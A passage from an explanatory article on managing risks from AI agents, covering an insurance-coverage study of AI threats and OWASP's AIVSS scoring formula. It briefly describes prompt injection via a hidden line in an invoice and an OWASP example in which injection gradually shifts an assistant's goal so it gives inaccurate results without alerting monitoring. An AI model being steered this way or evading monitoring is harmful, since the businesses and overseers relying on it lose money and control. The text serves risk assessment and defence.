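The last difference is how often the controls have to work. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and makes an error in 5% of them, and a check catches 98% of those errors. Each month, a clerk has to sort out 49 rejected payments and one error gets through. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.5%, the clerk deals with about five payments a month and an error gets through roughly once every ten months. Reducing the model's error rate is therefore worth the effort, even if it never reaches zero.

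None of this contradicts OWASP's advice, which is about manipulated models. But a company that applied that advice to every kind of failure could end up with good limits on payments and no plan for reducing false answers.

### How insurers divide the same risks

Insurers also need to know the cause of a loss, because it can determine which policy pays. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats, taken largely from OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS, with 26 insurance products. The products are 14 that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, such as cyber and crime insurance, and six sets of exclusions.

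The researchers gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes:

- **Affirmative:** the insurer's public material names the threat or uses wording broad enough to include it.
- **Silent:** the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes the threat, so a claim would depend on disputed wording.
- **Excluded:** the policy expressly rules the threat out.
- **No public position:** the product does not address the threat, or there is too little evidence to tell.

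Three people coded each combination independently, using language models to help find sources. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they could not agree. Only 461 combinations (32%) had any public position. Of these, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

| Threat in the study | Affirmative | Silent | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 8 | 5 | 2 |
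| Direct prompt injection | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks that run up computing costs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shadow AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Hallucination is among the threats that insurers most often say they cover. Leung and colleagues judge that it meets all six of their tests for an insurable risk, including that losses are random and independent of one another and that an insurer can assess their probability. Sellers of cover include Armilla, Munich Re and AIUC, which ties its policy to an audit against its own AIUC-1 standard.

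Some policies also explicitly cover injection, but Leung and colleagues expect most injection claims to remain under cyber insurance, with AI policies adding cover for things like model error. They considered whether injection claims would move to AI policies, since some insurers describe attacks on a model as a failure of its performance. However, they point out that cyber insurance has tended to absorb new kinds of attack, such as ransomware. The stolen credentials and data that often follow an injection also fit the existing wording of cyber policies.

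The furniture maker's £4,200 loss could be hard to claim under either label. If the cause was injection, its cyber insurer might ask whether a hidden line in an invoice counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, since the fraudster never logged in to anything. This is the study's example of disputed wording. If the cause was hallucination, several of the AI products might not cover the loss because they are liability policies, which pay claims that other people bring against the policyholder. They could help a company whose chatbot had misled a customer, but probably not one that had sent its own money to the wrong account.

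Agent sprawl is even harder to insure. No product in the study expressly covers shadow AI, partly because it involves employees' deliberate choices. A forgotten agent that the company once approved is not quite shadow AI, but an insurer might be equally reluctant to cover an agent missing from the company's inventory. No single entry among the 55 threats matches runaway action. The closest entry for a costly loop describes an attack, and no product expressly covers that either.

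For some risks, Leung and colleagues recommend changing the system before buying insurance. One is the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. They advise removing one of the three. The accounts-payable agent needs all three to do its job, but a fixed supplier register at least limits its outside communication.

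The study's own analysis of dependence on a few model suppliers limits its confidence about hallucination. An insurer can spread the cost across its customers if their agents make unrelated mistakes, but many customers could claim at once if an update makes a popular model hallucinate on one kind of invoice. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such linked losses across an insurer's customers, and they consider this the one truly new problem in insuring AI.

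The results describe what insurers advertise. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so they treat the affirmative figures as an upper limit. They had no data on what insurers have paid in claims. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, they found little relation between how often a threat occurs and how many products cover it. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it.

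### Scoring severity

A company that has classified a risk may also want to know how urgent it is. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) gives flaws in agents a score from 0 to 10. It starts with a score from CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging:

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

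- ***B*** is the CVSS score.
- ***F*** is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1.
- ***T*** depends on known attacks. It is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.50 if no exploit is known.
- ***M*** depends on the safeguards. It is 1.00 for weak or absent ones, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

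In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results without alerting the monitoring system. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is small. The ten factors add up to 6.5, and OWASP uses the default of 0.97 for known attacks. The uplift is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no safeguards, the final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from low to high severity.

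When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. Small judgements can move a flaw from one severity band to another. If the assistant forgot everything at the end of each session, its memory factor would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the score from 7.1 to 6.7, which counts as medium. The safeguards have an even larger effect. OWASP chose a factor of 0.67 for strong safeguards to reflect the risk that remains after good mitigation, but this caps the score at 6.7, so no flaw with strong safeguards can rank as high or critical.

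AIVSS can score a hallucination that no attacker caused, but the score would not mean much, because CVSS measures how difficult an attack is and what access the attacker needs. OWASP works around this in another example, where a programming error leaves gaps in an agent's logs. OWASP treats an ordinary user as the person who triggers the fault, and the score rises from 5.3 to 8.3. The furniture maker could likewise treat an honest supplier whose invoice lacks bank details as the person who triggers the hallucination.

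The value for known attacks would still be a problem. Suppose the online assistant gave the same inaccurate results because it hallucinated, and the assessor left every other value unchanged. The score would again be 7.1 (high) with the default of 0.97, or 4.7 (medium) if the assessor chose 0.50 because there was no exploit. Neither choice describes an error that happens regularly without an attack. The formula also does not measure frequency directly, so an assistant that was wrong once in 10,000 answers could receive the same score as one that was wrong once in 10.

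OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS in March 2026 in a joint publication with AIUC-1 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). A crosswalk between AIVSS and the AIUC-1 standard is meant to let companies move from a scored risk to the standard's requirements. OWASP's separate *AIUC-1* (2026) matches the standard with the agentic Top 10.

AIVSS does not list hallucination among its ten core risks, though its tool misuse category includes agents that misread a tool's output. AIUC-1 has requirements for hallucination, including tests by an outside party at least every three months. For the furniture maker, those tests would be more informative than an AIVSS score, because they could measure how often the agent gets an account number wrong.
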